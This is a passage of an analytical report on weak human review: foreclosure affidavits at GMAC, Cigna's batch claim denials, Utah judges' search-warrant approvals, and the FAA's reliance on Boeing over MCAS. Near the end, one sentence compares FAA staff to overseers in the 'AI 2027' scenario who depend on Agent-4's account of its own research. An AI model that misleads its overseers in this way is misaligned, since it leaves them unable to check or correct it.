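In April 2011 the regulators ordered all 14 servicers to improve their staffing, training and quality control. Each servicer also had to hire outside consultants to review its foreclosures from 2009 and 2010 and find borrowers who had lost money through its mistakes, and then had to compensate those borrowers. *Foreclosure Review* (2012), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes these reviews.

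In February 2012, the federal government and 49 states reached the National Mortgage Settlement with the five largest servicers, including Ally. It was worth about $25 billion, most of it in relief for borrowers. The servicers agreed that anyone who signed an affidavit would first review the evidence for it. They also agreed not to pay staff in ways that rewarded haste, though that would have made no difference to Stephan. More usefully, each servicer had to check a statistically valid sample of its affidavits at least every quarter, which gave signers a reason to review the evidence.

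By April 2012 regulators had taken action against 16 servicers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Foreclosure Review*. The consultants' file-by-file review of old foreclosures became slow and expensive, and from January 2013 regulators let 15 of the servicers pay borrowers instead of finishing it. Many borrowers got their money sooner. But the servicers had not read the files when they should have, and most never had to complete the later review, so nobody found out how many of the foreclosures were wrongful.

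GAO later noted that in April 2013 one of the regulators told large and midsize banks to review each foreclosure before completing it. A review at that point can still stop a mistake, whereas the consultants could only recommend compensation for people who might already have lost their homes.

### Cigna's list of acceptable tests

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation into how Cigna, which covered or administered health plans for 18 million people, carried out these reviews.

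Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". After a patient has a test, the doctor's office sends Cigna a claim with one code for the test and another for the diagnosis. Software checks the codes against a list of the tests Cigna accepts for each condition. Cigna can pay automatically if they match. Otherwise the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims. According to former employees, these doctors signed denials electronically in batches without opening any patient's file. One former employee told the reporters, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

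Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way. At an average of 1.2 seconds each, that comes to about 100 hours of work in total. A monthly scorecard listed how many cases each doctor had handled. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, had refused 121,000 claims over the two months, and two others had refused more than 80,000 and 63,000. If Dopke worked 40 days in that time, she signed about 3,000 refusals a day, which would have taken her an hour at the average speed. Even if she had spent the whole workday on them, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

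The table compares her figures with Stephan's. The third column shows the most time each could have spent on one item in an eight-hour day with no other duties.

| Signer and period | Items a day | Most time per item | Reported time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephan, late 2009 | 476 | 60 seconds | No estimate |
| Stephan, June 2010 | 400 | 72 seconds | 5 to 10 minutes, for some affidavits |
| Dopke, early 2022 | 3,000 | under 10 seconds | 1.2 seconds, average for all Cigna's doctors |

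Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, helped set up the system after Cigna recruited him in 2010 to find savings. Refusing a claim ordinarily involved a nurse and then a doctor, and could cost a few hundred dollars. Many tests cost no more than that, so Cigna had been paying for them. The list let it refuse these claims cheaply. Muney told the reporters that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more doctors, which would not be efficient.

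The figures support his point about cost. If a proper review took five minutes, 300,000 claims would take 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full-time for the two months. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If each claim had needed a $200 review, Cigna would have lost money by refusing them. Cigna added the test, despite warning in its own presentation of "a negative customer experience".

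Some Cigna executives wondered whether refusals this fast were legal. A former executive who helped conceive the system recalled that they sent the idea to the company's lawyers, who approved it. The system saved money, and few patients complained. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients who were refused to appeal.

### How often the refusals were wrong

Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician who knew far more about medicine than most patients, was one of those who did appeal. Dopke had signed the refusal to cover his $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency, although the test had found one. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency, though he would probably have needed a test to have such a record. He then went to an independent reviewer, who found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid seven months after the test.

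One case cannot show how common such mistakes were, and nobody has published an examination of PxDx refusals like the federal examiners' review of foreclosure files. Appeals reveal only some of the errors. If a tenth of the 300,000 refusals were wrong, and 5 per cent of those patients appealed and won, Cigna would learn of only 1,500 of its 30,000 mistakes.

A congressional committee that asked Cigna for documents in May 2023 pointed to the company's Medicare Advantage plans, private plans for people on the government's health insurance for the elderly. ProPublica reported that members of those plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance, and that about 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded. Cigna therefore reversed about 16 per cent of these refusals. But the refusals concerned future treatment, and people probably appeal more often when they have a strong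 case, so neither percentage can be used as PxDx's error rate.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the investigation "biased and incomplete". It told the reporters that it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said these reviews happen after treatment, so they determine who pays and do not stop anyone from receiving care.

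The company gave a fuller account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document it filed jointly with patients who were suing it. According to Cigna, PxDx sends claims that do not meet its coverage policies to medical directors "for their review and sign-off". The directors look at the procedure, diagnosis code, relevant policy and other basic information, and approve the refusal if they agree. Cigna said doctors can work quickly because the policies already take account of the medical evidence. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

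Cigna has a reasonable point that a doctor does not need a patient's whole medical history to check whether a diagnosis code is on a list. But software can compare two codes without a doctor. Where the law requires a doctor, the purpose is to catch cases in which the codes leave something out. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims they received lacked even basic facts about the patient. A doctor who sees only what the software has already compared is unlikely to find a reason to disagree with it.

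### The lawsuit in 2026

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. The case is named after Suzanne Kisting-Leung, but her claim had not gone through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx refusal comes with its own letter, and that Kisting-Leung and two other plaintiffs had not received one. Because they had no evidence to the contrary, Judge Dale Drozd ruled that the three could not sue over the system, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, had received a letter that mentioned PxDx, but only learned what PxDx was from ProPublica's article.

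Judge Drozd dismissed the patients' claim to the benefits themselves but let some of them continue to argue that Cigna had failed in its duty to act in their interests and had broken California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) links this decision to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. At this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Drozd did not decide whether the doctors had spent 1.2 seconds on each claim.

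That question was still open in August 2026. Another plaintiff left the case that month, leaving two of the original six, and Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed 29 October as the filing date for the patients' request to represent a wider group of Cigna members, with arguments over it continuing into 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut, and the lawyers have arranged to question Cigna's witnesses only once for both.

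### State laws on who may refuse a claim

State legislatures have acted faster than the courts. A California law already required a licensed and competent doctor or other health professional to decide whether care was medically necessary, and the patients rely on it in their lawsuit. Since January 2025, another California law, Senate Bill 1120, has barred health insurers from letting AI or other software refuse care as medically unnecessary. The person who decides must consider the patient's medical history and circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent medical judgement.

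These laws apply to the practice Cigna's former doctors described, because a doctor who has to consider a patient's history cannot do so while signing fifty refusals in ten seconds. But neither law sets a minimum time for a review or limits how many claims a doctor may refuse in a day. Cigna maintains that its doctors do review the claims, and to check this an inspector would need records of what each doctor opened and for how long. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to employers who pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire a company such as Cigna only to run the plan.

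### Clerks and software

GMAC's problem was at least partly a shortage of staff. Its signing system relied on people checking documents, and the surge in foreclosures left them too little time. With more trained staff, the system could have worked as intended, which is why the regulators ordered servicers to hire and train people. Adding staff to review claims would have defeated the purpose of PxDx, which Cigna had set up to refuse small claims without paying for a full review. Cigna would have had no reason to go back to reading files when fewer claims came in.

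The two companies also differed in how they tracked their signers' work. Stephan kept no log of what he signed, though the notaries logged what they notarised. Cigna counted each doctor's cases every month and sent the doctors scorecards with the results. Its managers could have seen from the scorecards that one doctor had signed 121,000 refusals in two months, and asked how that was possible.

Clerks and lawyers who prepare papers by hand make scattered errors, and sometimes one of them notices that something looks odd, whereas software repeats an error on every claim that fits the same pattern. If Cigna's list wrongly omits a condition that warrants a certain test, the company will refuse every patient who has the test for that condition, and a doctor who glances at fifty of the refusals will find them consistent. But the repetition also makes the error easier to fix. Someone who spent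 an afternoon checking the list's entry for that test against the medical evidence, and then read a few dozen complete patient files, could correct the refusals for everyone affected.

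## Search warrants approved within minutes in Utah

Judges' work in Utah is much better documented than the reviews at GMAC, where Jeffrey Stephan kept no log of the affidavits he signed, or at Cigna, which disputes the only published figure for how long its doctors take. When police in Utah apply for a search warrant, software records to the second when the judge opens the application and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) used these records for the largest quantitative study of search warrants so far.

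### What the judge has to decide

The US Constitution requires police to get a judge's permission for many kinds of search, including most searches of homes. An officer sets out the facts in a sworn statement, and the judge decides whether they amount to probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed a crime and that the search will turn up evidence of it. The standard is low and vague. When a 1982 survey asked 166 judges to express it as a percentage of certainty, the average answer was about 45 per cent, but answers ranged from 10 to 90.

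The judge must also make sure the search goes no further than the evidence justifies. An officer looking for a large stolen television has no grounds to open small drawers. In *Do Judges Actually Read Search Warrants?* (2026), an episode of the podcast Proof Over Precedent, Thorley gives other examples of what a judge should notice, such as an address that does not exist or a request to search a second building with no reason given.

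The judge hears only from the officer. The person whose home or phone the police want to search usually does not know about the request, so they cannot argue against it.

Utah moved its search warrant process online in 2008. An officer fills in a template, and the judge on call gets an email or text message, sometimes in the middle of the night. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes* (2018), Judge James Blanch said he was on call for a week roughly every eight months and used a ringtone like an air raid siren so he wouldn't sleep through a request. He approves a warrant by clicking a green thumbs-up.

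The Utah records are unusually useful because they include the time each application was opened. The newspaper's first analysis, which had only the submission and approval times, showed that judges had approved half of the 2016 warrants within ten minutes, but the applications might have been waiting unopened for much of that time. The state later released the opening times too, which showed that judges had spent less than three minutes on nearly 60 per cent of the next batch.

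### How long the reviews took

De Figueiredo and his co-authors obtained records of 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020. More than 3,200 officers submitted them to nearly 120 judges. The judges approved 93 per cent at the first attempt and 98 per cent eventually. Those shares fall to 90 and 97 per cent when applications that officers withdrew are included.

The median review took 3 minutes and 3 seconds. For approvals alone, the median was 2 minutes and 50 seconds, and one approval in ten took less than a minute. These times are upper limits on how long the judge spent reading, because they also include editing and issuing the warrant and any interruptions.

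The median approved application is 979 words long, about four double-spaced pages. An average adult, who reads non-fiction at 238 words a minute, would need a little over four minutes to read it without stopping to think about probable cause, and would get through about 670 words in 2 minutes 50 seconds. To finish in that time, a judge would have to read about 345 words a minute, which is fast but not absurd for a lawyer reading a familiar kind of document.

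Judges can also skip parts of the application. Each one contains about 188 words of standard text and a description of the officer's training and experience. The facts of the case take up only 465 words in the median application, which an average reader could finish in just under two minutes. A judge who read only the facts would have nearly a minute left to decide. So the median time on its own does not prove that judges fail to read the facts, although de Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the applications they approved.

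Judges in the busiest district, which includes Salt Lake City, together received about 15 applications a day, and a district usually has one judge on call. Reading 15 applications of median length would take about an hour, which one person could easily manage, whereas Stephan had 400 documents a day. The judge on call does have other urgent work, including arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions. Applications across the state also rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 37 in 2019. But judges were approving warrants quickly before the increase and before the software. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Richard Van Duizend and others, who observed 84 warrant proceedings and recorded a median length of 2 minutes 12 seconds.

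Tech Policy Press published an argument that the inconvenience of the old process protected people, because officers would not make the trip to a judge without a strong case. If so, moving online may have weakened the applications, even though judges reviewed them just as quickly before.

### Strong applications, skilled skimming or no reading

The approval rate may be high because police send strong applications. They have reason to, since a refusal wastes the officer's time and a court may later throw out evidence from a bad search.

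De Figueiredo and colleagues could not test this explanation directly, because they had no independent measure of the applications' quality and could not obtain the text of rejected ones. They instead read 231 approved applications, chosen at random. As they had expected, most met the standard, but several rested on very little evidence. In one case a judge let police search everyone living at a house, although the officer had specific evidence only against the person who paid for the internet connection. The article gives no count of the bad approvals, so the sample does not provide an error rate.

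Approval rates also varied within the same district, where some judges approved almost everything and others less than 80 per cent. If nearly all applications were strong, the strict judges would have found little to refuse. The comparison is imperfect because judges do not receive applications at random. Officers told the researchers that they sometimes hold an application until a judge they prefer comes on shift. But if they save weaker applications for lenient judges, those judges approve more despite seeing worse applications, so the true difference in strictness is even larger.

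Another explanation is that experienced judges can handle routine applications quickly and well. Judges told the researchers that little reading is needed for a request to test a suspected drunk driver's blood, a near-copy of an earlier application, or a corrected version of one they have already refused. The researchers excluded each type in turn to see whether it accounted for the short times.

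| Approved applications | Median review time |
|---|---|
| All | 2 min 50 s |
| Drink-driving only | 1 min 58 s |
| Without drink-driving | 3 min 11 s |
| First submissions only | 2 min 53 s |
| Without near-copies | 2 min 38 s |

Drink-driving applications do go through faster, but leaving them out adds only 21 seconds to the median. Leaving out near-copies lowers it.

The researchers also found almost no relationship between an application's length and the time judges spent on it. The correlation was 0.069, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, and it was no higher when the researchers counted only the facts in each application. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026), de Figueiredo takes this as a sign of "perfunctory reading".

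The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few judges who open an application and leave it on the screen for hours can hide a real relationship in all the other cases. Some reviews were clearly very long, since the average approval took more than twice as long as the median. After controlling for warrant type, district, time and the judge's background, the researchers found that 600 extra words added about a minute. An average reader would need two and a half minutes to read that much. Judges seem to get through extra text about as fast as people can scan a page for particular words, so on average they are probably skimming.

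The fastest approvals are hard to explain as easy cases. The researchers looked at 1,863 applications that judges had approved within a minute, leaving out drink-driving cases and resubmissions. If judges were picking out easy cases, these applications should have been shorter or more repetitive than the rest, but they were neither. The median application had 438 words of facts, and the median review took 43 seconds. Reading that many words in that time would require about 610 words a minute, with no time left to click anything. About half the applications had a near-copy elsewhere in the records, so a judge may already have read something very similar, but some 900 had none.

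One of the 1,863 was a 2,700-word request to enter a home at night without knocking. An average reader would need more than eleven minutes to read it, and the judge approved it in 46 seconds. Another request took 39 seconds to approve. The officer had apparently filled in the form wrongly and given "a rose gold iPhone" as the place to search. The judge approved that wording, so the warrant named no person or address and, as written, allowed police to seize any phone that fitted the description. The mistake was probably harmless, but anyone who read the warrant should have caught it.

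De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that the process is not pure rubber-stamping. Judges refuse about 6 per cent of first applications, which they could hardly do without reading some of them. The researchers think judges catch the worst requests and miss subtler problems. The median refusal took almost seven minutes, more than twice as long as the median approval. A refusal should be quicker, since one missing element is enough to justify it, although judges also have to write down a reason. The pattern is consistent with judges expecting to approve and slowing down only when something looks odd.

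The statewide figures also hide large differences between judges. Most have a median review time of two to four minutes, but in the Salt Lake City district the slowest take nine or ten times as long as the fastest. A few judges in the state have a median of around one minute, and rubber-stamping is the most natural description of many of their approvals. Judges also spend about 13 seconds less per application for each year on the bench, which could reflect either skill or habit.

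### What judges and officials reply

Before the study, the Libertas Institute, a libertarian-leaning think tank, had obtained similar records and criticized these times, and judges and court officials responded in The Salt Lake Tribune (2019). Judge Todd Shaughnessy said an officer may have phoned beforehand to discuss the case. One crime scene can also produce as many as 70 applications that differ by a sentence or two, and he reads only the new part. De Figueiredo and colleagues' test of near-copies largely addresses the second point. They have no record of phone calls, though they understood from judges that such conversations are relatively rare.

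Michael Drechsel, a court administrator, argued that review should be measured by whether judges approve searches without probable cause, not by how long they take. Steven Burton, of the state's association of criminal defence lawyers, replied that a judge who approves an application without reading it carefully can be right only by coincidence. They were talking about different purposes of review. If officers submit good applications, a judge who reads none will still make few mistakes, but the officer is then the only safeguard. The law requires a judge so that people do not have to rely on the officer.

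The Utah Judiciary gave its fullest objection in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). It said it had told the researchers about inaccuracies in the data and problems with the method almost a year before publication, and that they had chosen not to make the corrections. KSL did not report what the inaccuracies were. The researchers do discuss reports from some judges that the software had kicked them out in the middle of a review, which might have restarted the clock. They found no sign of this, but admit that their version of the data would probably not show it.

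The judiciary also said that warrant reviews average about 12 minutes in its own data. This hardly contradicts the study, whose three-minute figure is a median. If nine reviews take three minutes each and a tenth takes 93, the average is 12 minutes and the median is still three. The study's average is about nine minutes, even without 17 reviews that supposedly lasted more than 60 hours.

Máximo Langer reviewed the article for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work. He found its concerns persuasive but noted that nobody knows how long a proper review should take or how many applications deserve approval. Chris Bertram, a retired deputy police chief, told KSL NewsRadio that the results were a reminder that police must do their part of the job exceptionally well.

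Blanch estimated in 2018 that a review usually took five to ten minutes. De Figueiredo and colleagues met judges who were shocked to hear that any review took less than a minute, and they suspect that nearly all judges overestimate the time they spend. Stephan vouched for checks he had not made, but a judge in Utah could approve applications almost unread while sincerely believing that the reviews were careful.

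### Why bad approvals rarely come to light

A defendant can ask the court to exclude evidence from an improper search, but few succeed. In a study of 7,500 criminal cases in three other states, defendants tried to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and succeeded in 0.69 per cent. Blanch had seen two challenges to a warrant in six years as a judge. Burton worried most about searches that find nothing, because the people involved never go to court, so they never challenge the warrant. When police get someone's data from a phone or email company, that person may never find out.

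According to de Figueiredo and colleagues, judges probably do not know how often the searches they approve turn up what the officer was looking for. They therefore learn little from their mistakes. But they do hear from officers waiting for an answer, and they will deal with the same officers again.

Some bad approvals become public because someone dies. In 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, broke down Breonna Taylor's door and shot her dead. The judge who approved the warrant had reportedly signed five no-knock warrants in 12 minutes. Investigations later showed that officers had lied to get the warrant, which the judge could not have discovered by reading the application. But a careful reader could have noticed that it contained little or no evidence that Taylor or her boyfriend was dangerous or likely to destroy evidence, as a no-knock entry requires.

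### Proposed remedies

De Figueiredo and colleagues do not blame individual judges, and they doubt that a minimum review time would help. A judge could leave the document open and do something else, so officers would wait longer for the same amount of reading. The recorded times would also be less useful to researchers, because judges would have a reason to stretch them.

They would rather have other people review the judges' work. A second judge could go over a randomly chosen hour of a colleague's decisions, or judges could discuss past decisions with police, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Research on tax audits suggests that people take more care when someone may check their work. The researchers also want judges to see their own review times and the results of the searches they approved. For the riskiest warrants, they suggest a compulsory check by a prosecutor or police chief, or a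 panel of judges. They would also like states to pay for more judges.

In 2019 Libertas and the defence lawyers proposed that judges should highlight or write down which part of an application established probable cause. Brian King, a state legislator, planned to sponsor a bill to require this. Judges would find it harder to meet this requirement without reading the application than to meet a minimum review time, though a judge in a hurry could still copy a likely-looking paragraph. The courts opposed the idea, saying there was no evidence that judges were violating anyone's rights.

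In 2022 Utah banned no-knock warrants in cases involving only minor offences, and required officers using them in more serious cases to identify themselves aloud. The law limits which warrants judges may approve, but they can still approve one in 46 seconds.

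## The Boeing 737 MAX and a regulator that relied on the manufacturer

When Boeing sought approval for the 737 MAX, a new version of its best-selling airliner, its employees wrote the account under review, as police officers do for judges in Utah. But other Boeing employees approved most of it on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor gave false readings. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

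### Company employees who act for the regulator

An airliner cannot enter service in the United States until the FAA has found that its design meets the safety rules. The FAA has too few engineers to examine every system, and the manufacturer's engineers often know the systems better, so for more than 50 years the FAA has authorised some industry engineers to run tests, check documents and determine whether a design complies. These delegates act for the FAA, but most work for the manufacturer, which pays and supervises them. The FAA is supposed to review new, unusual and safety-critical items itself.

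Delegates used to deal regularly with a contact at the FAA. Under a programme that took full effect in 2009, the FAA authorises the company as a whole, and Boeing appoints and manages its own delegates. Boeing managers stand between them and the FAA's specialists, partly so that the specialists have fewer questions to answer, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. This saved the specialists time but reduced their contact with the people who knew the aircraft best. Delegates first had to try to solve problems inside Boeing. They could contact the FAA directly only to clarify one of its methods, and then had to summarise the conversation for Boeing.

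The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's delegated organisation and 45 in the FAA office that oversaw it (*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019). Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, or one for every 62 delegates. They had to supervise the delegates and examine the work the FAA had not delegated. The office had two technical staff on each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with little experience.

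The FAA split its approval of the MAX into certification plans, each setting out how Boeing would show that a given part of the aircraft met the rules. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 plans to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

### How MCAS grew

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher so they would clear the ground. With the engines there, pilots felt the control column's resistance slacken, when it should have stayed smooth, in a steep, high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test. Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to correct this. When the nose points too far above the oncoming air, MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed,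 in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

In early 2016 test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly at low speed when close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original limit. The aircraft had two sensors to measure its angle to the air, but MCAS used only one at a time, so one faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. An earlier version, which Boeing had built for a military tanker, used at least two sensors and could move the stabiliser only once per activation.

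Boeing relied on pilots to correct a false activation of MCAS. It assumed that they would take one second to notice and three more to respond, figures that come from FAA guidance for test flights. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing considered manageable. At this rate, MCAS would reach its original limit in just over two seconds and its new limit in nine, so a slow response allowed much more movement than before.

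The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. Unlike airline pilots, test pilots know which fault is coming. Even so, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator in November 2012, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted this in an internal document in 2015 and kept it through six updates, but never told the FAA.

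Some Boeing employees saw the danger. In December 2015 an engineer who was also an FAA delegate asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The following June, after a test pilot had struggled against repeated MCAS activations, the same engineer recommended looking into the problem. Colleagues decided that pilots could cope. Nobody passed these concerns to the FAA, and no rule required anyone to do so.

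### What the FAA's engineers saw

The FAA had known about MCAS from the start. Boeing's 482-slide briefing in May 2012 included two lines of text that mentioned MCAS and presented it as a minor modification, according to Insurance Journal (2020). A year later, Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact", so they agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing system that also adjusts the stabiliser. A Boeing delegate, whose job was to represent the FAA, approved the plan.

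Two safety analyses dealt with MCAS, one for the stabiliser and one for the flight-control computers. The FAA at first kept the authority to approve both. In December 2016 it accepted Boeing's latest version of the stabiliser analysis and delegated the approval to Boeing. The following January it rejected the flight-control computer analysis because some of the information needed correcting, so someone at the FAA had read at least part of it. In the same step, the FAA delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing.

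But Boeing left information about MCAS out of the documents it gave the FAA, so careful reading could not have revealed it. Boeing's managers approved the MCAS redesign on 30 March 2016, and the company's internal requirements gave the new limit of 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement that same day. The certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment were never updated to cover the extension to low speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the changes, including MCAS's much greater power to lower the nose, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The FAA also received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, while Boeing kept important assumptions behind it in internal papers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned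 from the documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

A few hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot emailed a different FAA group, which evaluated pilot training, and asked to leave MCAS out of the flight manual. The official there, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group about MCAS, but a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the next year.

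After the first crash, FAA staff reexamined the paperwork and concluded in a draft review that an independent reader could not have understood the whole system from the safety assessment. Yet they also found that Boeing had not violated any certification requirement.

### Why the change escaped notice

The shortage of engineers is the easiest cause to measure. With more engineers, the FAA could have kept more of the certification plans for its own review and asked more questions, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have made MCAS safer. But a new engineer who spent a month reading the plans would have learned about the older, weaker version of MCAS. Extra time would have helped only if the engineer looked beyond the documents, for instance by asking a test pilot what MCAS did at low speed.

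Information about MCAS was also scattered over several certification documents, because many of the MAX's documents were revisions of papers for the previous 737. Some FAA staff saw the stronger version of MCAS during test flights, but the official who dealt with the manual had not heard of it. The certification process produced 88 "issue papers", which settle how difficult or unusual features will meet the rules, and none was about MCAS. The Joint Authorities team thought that such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilot's main control over the nose. Hiring more people would not have fixed this, and dividing the work among them might have scattered the information further.

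Boeing was also in a hurry, having launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. One of its main goals was to let pilots of older 737s switch to the MAX without simulator training. Any sign that MCAS was new threatened both the schedule and that goal. In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39 per cent of its delegates said they had experienced undue pressure.

The FAA received Boeing's formal risk assessment of MCAS only a few months before it certified the aircraft. According to Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*, FAA managers told the inspector general that this was not unusual. But by that stage, a regulator who finds a serious fault has to hold up an aircraft that the manufacturer has already built and sold.

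The FAA would have depended on Boeing's own account of its aircraft even with enough staff, tidy documents and no deadline. Boeing classified MCAS as an extension of an old system and judged that a false activation was not dangerous enough to require a second sensor. The FAA gave MCAS little attention because Boeing had presented it as a modest change. If Boeing's classification was wrong, it also made the FAA less likely to discover the mistake. The staff in *AI 2027* are in a similar position when Agent-4 explains its own research to them. The inspector general later found that Boeing engineers sometimes approved designs for the FAA that they had worked on themselves, according to World of Aviation.

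### Boeing's and the FAA's replies

Boeing told the House committee in September 2020 that it had never hidden MCAS. Its employees had mentioned MCAS by name to the FAA many times over the years and had called it "new". They had told the FAA that it now worked at low speeds, and FAA staff had watched it do so in test flights.

The committee accepts that Boeing disclosed the existence of MCAS but objects to the way Boeing described it. The Joint Authorities team, which included FAA employees, reached much the same view of what the agency knew. It described the FAA as "not completely unaware of MCAS", with the information too fragmented for anyone to see its importance. This agreement matters because Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, which accuses the FAA of having been captured by Boeing, and a reader might suspect exaggeration.

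Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, defended leaving MCAS out of the manual. He argued that pilots needed to know how to fly the aircraft and that details of every system would get in the way. Boeing has since agreed to include the information. In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had both followed the established process, but considered that process inadequate and made 14 recommendations. The FAA agreed with all of them, though the inspector general's office still lists two as open.

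### The record of delegation

Delegation also has a strong safety record. From 2010 to 2018, accidents on American airlines killed one passenger in about 90 million flights, according to Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head. Four American companies approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018, so the large share that the FAA delegated on the MAX was not unusual. The Joint Authorities Technical Review judged that extensive delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe, provided the regulator stays properly involved.

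This is good evidence against ending delegation. Ending it would also require the FAA to find hundreds of experienced engineers. But most of the airliners flying in those years were designed before Boeing began appointing its own delegates under the 2009 arrangement, so their record is weak evidence of how well that arrangement works. Boeing's 787 was certified under it. Regulators grounded the 787 in 2013 after two batteries caught fire, and accident investigators found that Boeing had left the worst effects of a battery fire out of its safety assessment. The FAA had reviewed the assessment without noticing the omission.

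### The 2020 law

When Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors, the FAA kept the job of deciding whether the changes met the rules, HSToday reported. The aircraft returned to service in the United States at the end of 2020, and Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act that December.

Several of the law's provisions correspond closely to the MCAS case. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and how it can fail. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical new design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. The FAA must also approve each new delegate at a company that makes airliners, and it gives delegates FAA advisers to consult. It can impose larger fines on manufacturers that put undue pressure on delegates, according to Fierce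 Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

Under these rules, Boeing would have had to disclose the redesign and the single sensor, and a delegate worried about the sensor could have raised the concern with someone outside the company. The FAA still has to rely on the manufacturer to describe the system accurately, but a false or incomplete description is now easier to punish.

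The law also set up an expert panel, which published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised its delegates in a way that made interference harder. But managers could still retaliate against a delegate through decisions on pay and layoffs.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused exit flew off a nearly new 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight, but nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that others could repair rivets beside it, and nobody had recorded that it was opened. A record would have prompted an inspection once the panel was back in place.

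The fault lay in how Boeing had built this particular aircraft, not in its design, so even a perfect design review would not have prevented the accident. In 2025 the board blamed Boeing for failing to train and supervise its factory workers properly. It also found that the FAA had not made Boeing fix repeated problems with its records of removed parts. Mike Whitaker, who then led the FAA, had told senators in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off, focusing on paperwork audits when it should have done more inspections. Such audits are unlikely to catch work that nobody recorded.

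After the accident, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 new 737 MAX aircraft a month. It has since raised the limit, which reached 47 in the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

### Boeing's authority in 2026

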